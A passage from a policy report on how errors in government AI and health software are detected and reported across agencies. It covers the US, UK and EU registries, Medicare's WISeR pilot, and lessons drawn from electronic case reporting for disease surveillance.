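Britain asks for several facts that OMB does not. Central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the template for these records, has fields for the model's name, version and performance, and for how often and how widely the department uses the tool. Departments answer in their own words, so one may give an error rate while another gives only a general assurance.

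Departments were slow to comply. The government made the records compulsory in February 2024, but the parliamentary committee mentioned earlier found that departments had published only 33 by January 2025. The requirement also does not cover local councils, which run some benefits, much as the US federal inventory leaves out the states.

The EU's AI Act instead organizes records by product. A supplier registers each high-risk system in a central database, and every public authority that uses the system also registers, with a link to the supplier's entry. AI that decides whether people qualify for essential public benefits is high-risk under the Act. An official who learned of a fault in such a product could, in principle, use these links to find the other public authorities using it. The links would not help with a fault in a base model that several products share. Police and immigration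 uses are registered in a section that the public cannot see.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions.

| Fact needed to trace or measure a shared fault | US federal inventory | British records | EU register |
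|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | Yes, but agencies may remove it from public versions | Each tool has its own published record | Each authority links to the supplier's entry |
| Supplier | Yes, but often blank | Yes | Yes |
| Base model and version | No | Yes | Identifies the product, not necessarily the base model |
| Number of decisions | No | Asks how often and how widely the department uses the tool | No |
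| Measured errors | No | Asks about the model's performance | No figures from the authority that uses it |

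## Where reports of failure go, and who can see across agencies

A caseworker at one of the thirty food-aid agencies notices that the software has counted a claimant's back pay as regular monthly income. She corrects the claim, the family gets its food aid, and it may well end there. If she mentions the error to her supervisor, he may blame a blurred pay slip. If he suspects the software, the agency's IT staff may open a ticket with the supplier, which can change a setting for that one customer and close the ticket without telling the other twenty-nine agencies.

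Reports are lost at every step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody at an agency recognises the misread pay slips as a software fault, a 40% chance that this person tells a manager, and a 25% chance that the manager tells an outside body. The chance that the agency reports the fault is then 5% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

### One reporting desk or six

If all thirty agencies have the fault and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, a central desk will receive at least two reports about 45% of the time. The chance of no reports is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, and the chance of exactly one is 30 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or 34%.

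If the agencies are instead divided among six regional desks, with five agencies each, any one desk has a 2.3% chance of receiving two or more reports, and the chance that at least one desk does is about 13%. The agencies still send 1.5 reports on average, but the reports usually land on different desks, where each looks like a local problem. If every agency keeps its reports to itself, nobody sees more than one.

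Better reporting only partly makes up for dividing reports among six desks. If the manager in the example becomes twice as likely to tell an outside body, each agency's chance of reporting rises from 5% to 10%. The chance that one of the six desks sees two reports is then 40%, still slightly lower than the central desk's chance at the 5% reporting rate.

A central desk that can question the other agencies can act on the first report. Even at the lower rate, at least one of the thirty agencies reports the fault 79% of the time, and the desk could then ask the other twenty-nine to run the same pay slip through their systems. CMS did roughly this with Medicaid renewals in 2023.

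Two reports can also arrive by coincidence. If each agency has an independent 5% chance of reporting an unrelated, local problem with the same product, the central desk will receive two of those just as often. So the desk needs to know what went wrong as well as which product was involved. Even two matching reports are only a good reason to check for a shared fault.

### What federal agencies have to report

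OMB is the obvious candidate to collect reports of failure from federal agencies. A 2025 GAO review summarises what agencies must send OMB under the current policy, including their AI inventories and any waivers of the safeguards on high-impact AI, but the summary includes no duty to report a system's mistakes. An agency therefore has to report a decision to skip a required test, but apparently not that a tested system has wrongly refused claims.

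In its 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB directed agencies to share tools, contract wording and other lessons through an online repository that GSA develops. This cross-agency repository was not set up to collect reports of failure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four agencies were not prepared to contribute to it: the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself. None systematically collected lessons from buying AI, and officials said this was because their own policies did not require it.

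GAO examined only 13 purchases in depth and chose them for variety, so the sample can't show how often agencies lose useful information. But GAO also read the four agencies' AI policies and confirmed that none contained such a requirement. All four agreed in April 2026 to add one, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July.

In one of the 13 purchases, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to judge from aerial images how badly a disaster had damaged buildings. Staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no written record. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, so colleagues responding to the next disaster under the same contract might have had to discover the problem again. By February 2026, FEMA had retired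 the system.

FEMA also couldn't share the model's output with federal and state partners, because it hadn't obtained the data rights when it signed the contract. A partner with its own damage surveys might have found the same weakness by comparing them with the output.

Information can get lost within a department too. Veterans Affairs tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk, then dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Staff recorded no lessons from the trial, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

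The repository would help with this kind of problem if agencies filled it. A buyer could learn that a model had trouble with certain buildings, or copy a contract clause that requires the supplier to announce updates. But it collects purchasing advice, so a caseworker with a misread pay slip would have no reason to look there. It is also a federal project, while the thirty food-aid agencies belong to states and counties.

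### Incident laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving the caseworker somewhere to report the discovery. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*. A public authority that uses the system must also monitor it and pass relevant information to the supplier. If the authority identifies a "serious incident", it must immediately tell the supplier and then the national regulator. The supplier must also report the incident to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning about it, and national authorities must notify the European Commission.

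The supplier and the Commission would therefore both receive reports from many agencies. The weakness is the reporting threshold, because a serious incident must involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused benefits claim could probably qualify only under the last of these, and an official looking at a single file may not be able to tell a breach of rights from an ordinary mistake. The supplier's monitoring should still cover less serious errors, but the regulator may never hear of them.

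The proposed postponement of the Act's high-risk rules would also delay these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for systems that decide benefits claims.

California and New York also have incident reporting laws for AI, but they cover much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful models. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

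An update that makes thirty agencies refuse 300 more eligible families a month would not meet these definitions. The laws also place the reporting duty on the model's developer, so a company that builds a benefits product on another company's model would normally not have to report failures, and neither would the agency that uses the product.

### What suppliers can see

The food-aid supplier can't tell which refusals were wrong, but it may be the first to notice that something has changed. If the product runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can see that recommendations to refuse rose at all thirty agencies in the week of the update.

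A contract can give the supplier a reason to track wrong refusals. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, described below, companies lose their payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal. But they still learn only about patients who appealed.

Agencies also have good reasons to keep some information from suppliers. OMB's purchasing memo says that when agencies independently test an AI system, the supplier should not have access to the test data. A supplier with access could tune its product to pass. But because the supplier can't see the data, the agency has to tell it what went wrong, and FEMA's experience suggests that the agency may do so without leaving a record for anyone else.

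Some contracts give agencies little power to make suppliers look for faults. To save time, FEMA used an existing contract to buy another tool, which helped communities draft plans for reducing disaster risks. Officials told GAO that the contract did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warns that agencies that acquire AI this way, without contract terms written for it, face a greater risk that its reliability will decline over time.

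A supplier that finds a shared fault has commercial reasons to repair it quietly. Announcing the fault could lead thirty customers to demand refunds, give lawyers evidence and let competitors use it against the supplier at the next tender. A quiet repair still protects future claimants, which is most of what an agency wants. But the families who lost food aid before the repair would get it back only if the agencies knew which refusals to reopen.

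### What a shared platform can see

USAi is a GSA platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' AI models for chat and administrative work. Because many agencies use it, GSA could notice problems that no single agency would.

GSA already does one of them. It runs leading models through the same performance tests and compares the results over time, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. If a new version were worse at reading documents, and the tests covered this, GSA could find out before any agency complained. One set of tests would also serve all the agencies that use the model.

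USAi's records of everyday use are less useful for this purpose. GSA told GAO that it was pursuing pricing based on usage instead of a fee for every employee, which requires some central count of usage. GSA's privacy policy and contract terms limit how suppliers can access the conversations. GAO's account mentions no record of whether the answers were right. If a caseworker asked a chatbot to summarise a claimant's file and the summary left out a child, a log of the conversation might contain the mistake, but the decision that followed would be recorded in another system.

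Limiting suppliers' access protects the public, because the conversations may include personal details. It also makes it harder for suppliers to notice their own models' mistakes, so detecting them depends more on GSA's tests. USAi would not have helped with the food-aid update in any case, because state benefits agencies run that product on separate systems.

### One programme with six suppliers

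Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, offers a rare chance to see what a single programme owner can detect. In January 2026 CMS, which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, now need approval in advance. A different company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every refusal. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings.

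CMS is the customer of all six companies, so it can compare them. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims also send it status reports, which include how many requests arrive and how quickly the companies answer. In Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Cohere Health, the supplier for Texas, refers questions to CMS "as they govern the data", and the head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's supplier, also defers to CMS on refusal rates across the programme.

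CMS used this position quickly, sending information requests or demands for corrective action to four of the six suppliers by the end of March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

| Supplier and state | Date of letter | What CMS objected to | Supplier's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
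| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extension | No written reply in the records |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical problems |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusals | No written reply in the records |

Three months is fast compared with the Medicaid renewal error, which may have lasted a decade. But most of these problems were easy to see. Doctors complain when a portal does not open or a letter never comes, and delays are easy to measure. Only the letter to Virtix raised doubts about the refusals themselves. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

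The four suppliers ran separate systems and had different problems, but a short timetable may have contributed to all of them. CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it six months later. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and had too little time to prepare. According to the records, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, citing changing requirements and a lack of time. If the timetable was the common cause, the fault was CMS's, and a programme owner is poorly placed to investigate its own mistakes.

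### What the Texas figures mean

The most widely quoted numbers about WISeR come from Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve. The arithmetic is right, because out of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first and 22 of those (58%) were approved later.

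This does not mean that the AI was wrong 58% of the time, because a request that Cohere's software flags goes to a clinician for review, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. A flag therefore marks a request as doubtful rather than refusing it, and many doubtful requests will turn out to be fine. Some requests may also have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, Cohere's chief medical officer says he expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what paperwork the programme needs.

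The figures show that clinicians in Texas were not simply confirming the software's doubts, which is encouraging. But they do not show whether any of the 16 refusals in every 100 requests were wrong, or how many of the 62 immediate approvals should have received a closer look. A different contractor, Novitas, hears appeals against the refusals.

Nonalgorithmic presents the Texas figures alongside the government records released in October 2026 and credits such records with revealing how often review changed the answer. But the figures were already public in March, when Healthcare Dive attributed them to a Washington Post article published that month.

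### Comparing six suppliers fairly

Humata says it immediately approves 88% of requests in Oklahoma, compared with 62% for Cohere in Texas. Both companies review requests for the same pilot, so the gap needs an explanation. Cohere's software may be stricter, or Humata's may miss problems. Doctors in Texas may also request different procedures or send less complete paperwork, and the two companies may have measured approvals at different times.

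CMS would struggle to separate these explanations using the ordinary records because each supplier has one state to itself, so any difference between Cohere's and Humata's results could reflect differences between Texas and Oklahoma. CMS could get around this by sending the same few hundred past requests, with names removed, to all six suppliers and comparing their answers with those of a panel of clinicians.

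Approval rates alone can be misleading. Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request in Ohio until its software was ready. During that time, it would have had the highest approval rate of the six without reviewing any requests. An analyst who did not know this might have attributed Ohio's results to a model that approved requests too readily, and then mistaken the start of real reviews for a sudden fault.

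According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained from CMS, two suppliers refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. That could reflect a faulty system, many unjustified requests or a supplier responding to its financial incentives. CMS adjusts payments for the timeliness and accuracy of decisions, but EFF found that a low quality score cuts a supplier's pay by only 5% to 10%. Since suppliers earn money from refusals that stand, CMS has good reason to recheck a random sample of refusals instead of relying on appeals.

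Accounts also differ on who makes the decisions that such a test would measure. CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. According to Hanson, GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred some authority over payment decisions to the companies. An anonymous engineer at one supplier told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI differs little from the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. If the engineer is right, a high refusal rate might reflect the decisions of CMS's staff more than any supplier's model.

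### Who learned what CMS knew

CMS could monitor all six suppliers, but for months the public had no access to its findings. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter complaining that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data on WISeR. CMS's warnings to the suppliers became public only because EFF had sued for records in March.

EFF released about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October. According to EFF, the October batch contained the letters to the four suppliers, applications from companies that wanted to take part, and contracts for evaluating the pilot. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) analyzes that batch and calls for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

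CMS had not commented on the letters when Hanson's article appeared. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) sets EFF's criticisms beside CMS's description of the pilot, which was published before the October release. In that description, CMS says that clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" and that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. A CMS spokesperson also said in June that poor performance by a supplier would lead to corrective action. The letters support the spokesperson's claim, but they cannot show whether the clinicians had enough time and independence to overrule the software.

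The delay in publishing matters beyond traditional Medicare. Four of the WISeR suppliers also review treatment requests for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover 55% of people on Medicare, according to Think Global Health. If a private plan using one of the four companies in CMS's letters had known about the problems, it could have checked its own backlog and refusals in the spring. EFF's lawsuit made the information public when the letters were at least seven months old.

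No agency has the position in food aid that CMS has in WISeR. States and counties sign the contracts, so no single customer receives reports about all thirty systems or can threaten to withhold payment for all of them. Medicaid is in between, because CMS oversees the programme that all the states run but does not buy their eligibility software.

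## What health data standards achieved for disease surveillance

For about twenty years, the United States has tried to give public health officials a common view of infectious disease across thousands of separate hospitals and clinics. Nearly all hospitals now have suitable software, and most send reports to health departments. Congress ordered HHS to build a national network to bring the data together, but HHS has still not done so.

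### Three rounds of federal rules

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 created the EHR payments that began in 2011. To qualify, a hospital had to buy software with federal certification, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) oversees, and show CMS that it was making "meaningful use" of it. According to Barker, Chang and colleagues (2024) in *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, CMS first measured how hospitals captured and shared data, then in 2014 added a second stage covering clinical processes.

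The payments seem to have led more hospitals to adopt EHRs. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals with an EHR rose by 7 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, before the payments began, and by 28 points over the next two years. But among doctors' practices, which could also get payments, the share rose by 11 points in the first period and only 12 in the second. ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that over 99% of hospitals had certified software by 2024, compared with fewer than 10% with a fully electronic system about 15 years earlier.

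Hospitals could own the software and still be unable to exchange records. In 2014 only 23% could find, send, receive and integrate patients' information electronically. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 tried to stop *information blocking*, in which a software company or care provider obstructs the exchange of health records. It also led to a common set of rules for connecting health data networks, which went into operation in late 2023. By then 70% of hospitals did all four at least sometimes. Most of this exchange helps doctors treat patients who have received care elsewhere, and health departments benefit only indirectly.

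The rule that matters most for disease surveillance came in January 2022. Until then, CMS had let hospitals choose which public health data to send, up to three kinds. It now required four:

- vaccinations, for state immunization registries
- *syndromic surveillance*, which tracks patients' symptoms before doctors have confirmed a diagnosis
- laboratory results for notifiable diseases
- electronic case reports (eCR), which an EHR sends automatically when a patient may have a notifiable disease

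Hospitals had previously been able to meet CMS requirements with other kinds of data, which held back case reporting. ONC noted in a brief on its 2022 hospital survey that few hospitals therefore wanted software that could send case reports.

### How a case report reaches a health department

Suppose a clinic in Utah records a positive test for gonorrhea. Without electronic case reporting (eCR), someone at the clinic has to phone, fax or mail the details to the health department, or enter them on its website. eCR lets the clinic's software start the process instead. ONC's certification rule, *§170.315(f)(5) Transmission to public health agencies*, requires the software to keep a table of trigger codes for conditions that may need reporting and to check each visit against it.

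*Evaluation of Electronic Case Reporting* (2026), from Western Michigan University's Evaluation Center, describes what happens next. The report goes to a central platform associated with the country's public health laboratories, where a second system compares it with the conditions that Utah's health department wants reported. If the case qualifies, the platform sends the report to the department, where an epidemiologist can decide whether it is a real case and needs a follow-up.

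Each health department writes its own rules for the central system. In late 2024, Utah had written rules for about 170 conditions, Florida for 111 and Colorado for 78. The states can therefore share the system without agreeing on what to report. Benefits agencies would need a similar arrangement, since their income limits and procedures differ.

The reports follow a standard from HL7, an organisation that sets formats for health data. A shared format lets a computer find the field for pregnancy, for example, but doesn't ensure that every doctor uses it. One health department needed six months to work out how to extract pregnancy status, because doctors recorded it in different places, including free-text notes. In Utah's reports on three diseases, the field contained valid information for only 29.5% of female patients aged 12 to 50.

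A completed field can also mislead. If a patient declines to state their race, some systems can report the answer only as "other". An analyst who received thousands of these records would find no formatting errors, but would overestimate the number of people in that category.

Stricter standards can reduce this problem, but hospitals may not adopt them. Tiwari, Jha and colleagues (2026) trace this through several generations of HL7 standards in *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*. Hospitals widely adopted version 2, which they could customise so heavily that the same data could mean different things in different places. Version 3 defined meanings more tightly but was complex and rigid, and far fewer organisations adopted it. Newer standards rely partly on common vocabularies, so different laboratories can use the same code for the same test.

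Until the end of 2025, software could pass the certification test for case reporting by showing that it could produce a report, even if it didn't follow the industry's standard. An official at one health department told the Western Michigan evaluators that there was a big difference between "real-world capability" and what software companies claimed.

### How much the 2022 rule changed

The main evidence comes from a national survey in which hospitals describe their own reporting. *Electronic Public Health Reporting Among Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals, 2024* (Owusu-Mensah and Richwine, 2025) compares the results from before and after the rule.

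| Data that hospitals send electronically | Status from 2022 | 2021 | 2024 | Share of the 2021 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | Required | 92% | 97% | 63% |
| Syndromic surveillance | Required | 85% | 94% | 60% |
| Laboratory results | Required | 86% | 94% | 57% |
| Case reports | Required | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Public health registries | Optional, with bonus points | 65% | 81% | 46% |
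| Clinical data registries | Optional, with bonus points | 50% | 74% | 48% |

The last column shows how much of the gap closed, because a rate of 92% has little room to rise. For case reports, the share of hospitals not reporting fell from 47% in 2021 to 16% in 2024, which closed about two-thirds of the gap.

The requirement seems to have helped raise case reporting, but much of the 31-percentage-point increase would probably have happened anyway. Reporting to clinical data registries, which track patients with particular conditions, started from almost the same level and rose by 24 points without a requirement. Hospitals closed 57% to 66% of the gap for the required data and 46% to 48% for the optional data. The pandemic had made public health data a priority, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was spending money to modernise it. The comparison with optional data may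 slightly understate the requirement's effect, because bonus points gave hospitals some reason to send that data too.

The survey also changed after 2021 to let hospitals select more than one answer about how they sent each type of data. The table counts a hospital as reporting electronically even if its staff type cases into a web portal. In 2024, 71% of hospitals sent case reports directly from the EHR, which is closer to what the rule's supporters intended.

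The trend is much less impressive if only hospitals actively sending live data are counted. ONC found that 47% of hospitals were doing this for case reports in 2021, and the same share in 2022, the first year of the requirement. *Associations Between Hospital Structural Characteristics and Adoption of Public Health Data Integration* (Hamadi, 2026) analysed the 2023 survey and found that 1,119 of 2,263 hospitals, or 49%, were doing so. The samples are not identical, but there is no sign of a surge in the first two years. Either most of the real growth came in 2024, or many hospitals in the 84% were not yet actively sending live data.

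Among hospitals with the market-leading EHR, 79% sent case reports directly from it, compared with 62% of other hospitals. So the market concentration that lets one faulty update reach many customers may also help a reporting function spread. Size and money could explain some of this difference, though, since 55% of independent hospitals sent case reports directly from the EHR, compared with 78% of those in a larger system.

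The requirement was fairly lenient. CMS's *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) Promoting Interoperability Performance Category Measure* (2025), the version for individual clinicians, requires them to be in "active engagement" with a health agency to submit case reports. It exempts clinicians in places where no agency can receive the reports in the required format.

In 2025 the federal government further loosened the electronic case reporting (eCR) requirement. CMS's *Response to CDC's eCR Onboarding Temporary Pause* (2025) told hospitals in June that CDC had temporarily stopped connecting new healthcare organisations to eCR. In July, ASTP/ONC's *Electronic Case Reporting Certification Criterion Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) announced that ONC would relax enforcement of the software requirement, which was also covered by HTI-5, a deregulatory proposal issued in December. CMS's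 *Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Updates* (2026) confirmed that for 2025 a hospital would get full credit whether it answered "yes" or "no" on case reporting. This scoring gave hospitals that had not yet built the connection no reason to hurry, though those that had built it had little reason to remove it.

Reporting may continue for a while after a requirement ends. Hospitals no longer had to report their bed capacity from May 2024, and the reporting rate that year was only slightly lower than in 2023. But the survey began at about the time the requirement lapsed, and the government restored the requirement in November, so this was a very short test.

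### What health departments received

The hospital survey measures what hospitals send, not what health departments can use. Western Michigan University's Evaluation Center studied the reports health departments receive, working with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, one of the organisations behind eCR. Colorado's and Utah's health departments supplied data on reports they received between May and July 2025. Both covered syphilis and gonorrhea, and Utah also covered hepatitis C. Together they had about 41,000 electronic case reports and 25,000 laboratory reports.

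The evaluators sought the *positive predictive value* of case reports, the share that led to a confirmed or probable case, but only Utah could provide it. Of Utah's 1,525 reports, 74.5% did. The rate was 98.4% for gonorrhea, 76.3% for hepatitis C and 63.4% for syphilis. The evaluators excluded the negative tests for sexually transmitted infections that Utah also collects, because including them would have lowered the figure.

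In Utah, case reports picked up 275 (88.7%) of 310 confirmed or probable cases from healthcare organisations already connected to eCR, while laboratory reports picked up 308. This comparison favours the laboratories, because Utah normally needs a laboratory result to confirm any of these three diseases. Still, a health department that already received laboratory reports would have found very few additional cases of these diseases through eCR.

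eCR was also not reliably faster than laboratory reporting. In Utah the case report arrived before the laboratory report 75% of the time, but in Colorado only 12% of the time. The typical difference was about five minutes in either direction, which would not affect an investigation. Neither state could supply manual reports, so the evaluation could not compare eCR's speed with that of the phone calls and faxes it is meant to replace. The evaluators cite an earlier study of Covid-19 reports in Florida in which eCR reports arrived several days before manual ones.

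The clearest benefit was extra detail. In Colorado, 85% of case reports included the patient's race, compared with 49% of laboratory reports, although in Utah the laboratory reports were more complete. In separate interviews, health department staff said that case reports also included hospital stays, treatment and travel. Some had found tuberculosis cases that nobody had reported, and one small hospital had sent no reports until it adopted eCR.

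These interviews, with staff from six states in November and December 2024, also show that the use of eCR data lagged far behind the sending of it. Florida used eCR data in its surveillance system for 59 conditions and Minnesota for 72, while Nebraska used it only for Covid-19. Colorado stored the reports in a separate database that epidemiologists could consult, and Montana had them in a test system that epidemiologists rarely opened. Even Utah, the most advanced of the six, had not yet told any healthcare organisation to stop sending manual reports. A hospital in Montana could therefore have counted towards the 84% while its reports had almost no effect on anyone's work.

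The six states have probably made progress since then. Because both parts of the evaluation relied on volunteers, other states may be further behind. NC Division of Public Health's *Electronic Case Reporting (eCR)* describes North Carolina as in the early stages of connecting facilities. New Jersey has switched on one group of diseases at a time, starting with Covid-19 in January 2024 and adding listeriosis in April 2025, according to New Jersey Department of Health's *Diseases reportable via electronic case reporting (eCR)* (2026).

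None of these measures shows whether health departments now detect outbreaks sooner, which was one of the original hopes. To find out, researchers would have to compare how soon departments recognised similar outbreaks with and without the data.

### The network that three laws did not produce

In 2006 Congress gave HHS two years to build a national network to detect dangerous outbreaks in near real time. Congress gave HHS another two years in 2013 and repeated the order in 2019. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the network still did not exist more than 15 years after the first law. The report made 12 recommendations, all of which were still open in February 2026.

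The lack of a national health data network mattered in 2020. KFF Health News' *Congress Told HHS to Set Up a Health Data Network in 2006* describes a health department in rural North Carolina where nurses typed each Covid-19 case into five separate systems, one of them made of Excel spreadsheets. Staff watched the morning news to learn what other levels of government were doing. GAO's *Public Health Emergencies* reports that states also counted Covid-19 cases inconsistently, which made it harder for CDC to compare the counts.

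GAO blames HHS's management for much of the failure. HHS never formally decided whether CDC or the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which prepares for health emergencies, would lead the work. HHS told GAO in 2023 that the two were leading it together, but could not produce a document setting out their roles. When KFF Health News asked for comment, ASPR referred its reporters to CDC, which referred them to HHS. Jennifer Franks, who led GAO's review, pointed out that HHS had faced no penalties after three laws.

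Better management might not have been enough. Lauren Knieser, who used to work at ASPR, told KFF Health News that ten people asked what the network should look like might give ten different answers. State officials also had reason to be wary of federal systems. Alabama's chief medical officer said that an order to adopt a new vaccine tracking system in late 2020 had probably slowed the state down, because Alabama already had one that worked.

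Hospitals and public health agencies also faced practical obstacles. In the 2024 survey, 55% of hospitals cited technical complexity and 33% cited cost. Half thought that public health agencies lacked the capacity to receive at least one kind of data, the same share as in 2022. Some health departments agree, though hospitals may also be blaming others for their own delays. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Public Health Registries* warns that the state has limited capacity to test connections with new providers.

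Funding helps explain the imbalance. HITECH's incentive payments went to hospitals and doctors, while health departments relied largely on temporary Covid-19 funds to set up eCR. Some staff told the Western Michigan evaluators they doubted they could keep it running once those funds ended. One department had hired the equivalent of three and a half full-time staff just for eCR.

HHS's main defence is that it already has a system that provides the capability the laws called for. In April 2020 it launched HHS Protect, a platform that combines data from many sources. HHS told GAO in 2023 that the platform was serving as the "common operating picture" for health emergencies, and it had also set up an executive board to oversee it. This defence is reasonable because the laws called for a capability, and HHS may not need a separate network to provide it.

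GAO was not persuaded. State and public health organisations had questioned whether some of the data in HHS Protect were complete and accurate, and by February 2026 HHS had not shown GAO that it had defined the board's responsibilities. HHS's own statement in April 2023 also implies that HHS Protect was not yet the network Congress had asked for. HHS said it needed more money and that its long-term aim was to build on HHS Protect to "fully establish" a nationwide picture in near real time.

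More recently, CDC has been moving its national data on notifiable diseases to a single platform. This should eventually speed up its work, but CDC's *About Surveillance Updates* says the move postponed publication of the 2024 data until 2026. Citing unnamed CDC sources, AONL's *HHS pauses CDC infectious disease data project* reports that HHS has also indefinitely paused a CDC website that would have shown case counts for 127 conditions in one place.

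### How much of this applies to AI

If the federal government paid benefits agencies to adopt a common format for reporting AI errors, many would probably adopt it. The experience with disease data suggests that the government should also fund whoever receives the reports and make one office responsible for acting on them. Otherwise, agencies could send figures in the same format every month without anyone comparing them.

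Monitoring AI might be easier in one respect, because monthly error counts from benefits agencies would be far smaller than the case reports sent to health departments. Staff at three of the six health departments said that the size of case reports or the volume of data in them made them harder to use, and one EHR supplier's software sent so many updates that staff struggled to find what had changed.

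But someone first has to decide what to count, which is much easier for diseases because epidemiologists have agreed definitions of a case. For gonorrhea, a positive laboratory test is enough, and nearly all of Utah's reports were real cases. More of the syphilis and hepatitis C reports turned out not to be cases, and the evaluators suggest this may be partly because those definitions also require clinical information. A wrongful refusal of food aid is harder still to define, because two experienced reviewers might disagree about whether a payment counts as income.

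Benefits software also has nothing like a trigger code, since a wrongful refusal looks like any other in the records. The nearest equivalent is a successful appeal, which a computer could easily detect and report, but these reports would miss the many families who never appeal.

Health departments also receive reports of many diseases from two separate sources, doctors and laboratories. Utah could tell that eCR had missed 35 cases because almost all of them appeared in laboratory reports. A benefits agency usually has no second source, so it would have to recheck some of its own files to find out what its reports were missing.

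The other big difference is that state laws required doctors to report certain diseases whether or not they had electronic case reporting (eCR). Wisconsin tells providers that they must keep reporting even after they register for eCR. The federal rules automated an existing legal duty, which remained when CMS stopped scoring hospitals on case reporting for 2025. US agencies mostly have no comparable duty to report AI errors, so if the government introduced a reporting standard for them and later suspended it, the reports could stop.

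Agencies would also have more to lose by reporting than hospitals do, because an agency that reports wrongful refusals gives claimants' lawyers evidence against it, while a hospital that reports a case of gonorrhea admits no wrongdoing. Some agencies would probably report few errors unless the law required them to look for errors as well as report them.

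## How errors in health record software are detected and reported

A network that carries patients' records can work perfectly without revealing faults in the software that produced them. KFF Health News' *No Safety Switch*, an investigation with Fortune, describes two of the cases that have reached US courts. In California, surgeons removed most of a woman's left leg by mistake after an EHR system put another patient's cancer report in her file. In Vermont, a patient died after a doctor's order for a brain scan never got from the computer to the lab.

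A health department that received the California woman's record would have seen a valid name, a valid diagnosis and a date. In the Vermont case, the department would have received nothing, because the fault was a missing message. Public health messages have fields for test results and treatment, but a doctor who doesn't know the software has misfiled a result cannot mark the error.

Other software faults look like human error. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) gives the example of a doctor who means to choose penicillin from a drop-down menu but clicks the next item, penicillamine, a different drug. Any hospital with that menu could have the same accident, but its records will show only that a doctor ordered penicillamine. If a pharmacist notices and the doctor corrects the order, the correction will look like a change of mind. Someone with access to every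 prescription in the country could find the pattern, but only if they suspected the menu and knew which hospitals used it.

A hospital can often work out how an error happened from its system logs, which can record log-ins, keystrokes and the path that information took through the network. These logs usually stay in the hospital, and staff have little reason to examine them until they suspect the software. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found fewer reported errors than it had expected. It concluded that people often failed to recognise harm caused by health IT, and usually did not report the harm they did recognise.

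### The databank that nobody built

In September 2009, a few months after Congress approved the EHR payments, several dozen experts, most of them members of the American Medical Informatics Association, met outside Washington to discuss the risks. They proposed a national databank of deaths, injuries and near misses linked to the new software. Nobody built it, and four later proposals also failed to produce a national reporting system.

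| Date | Proposal | Who would have had to report | What happened |
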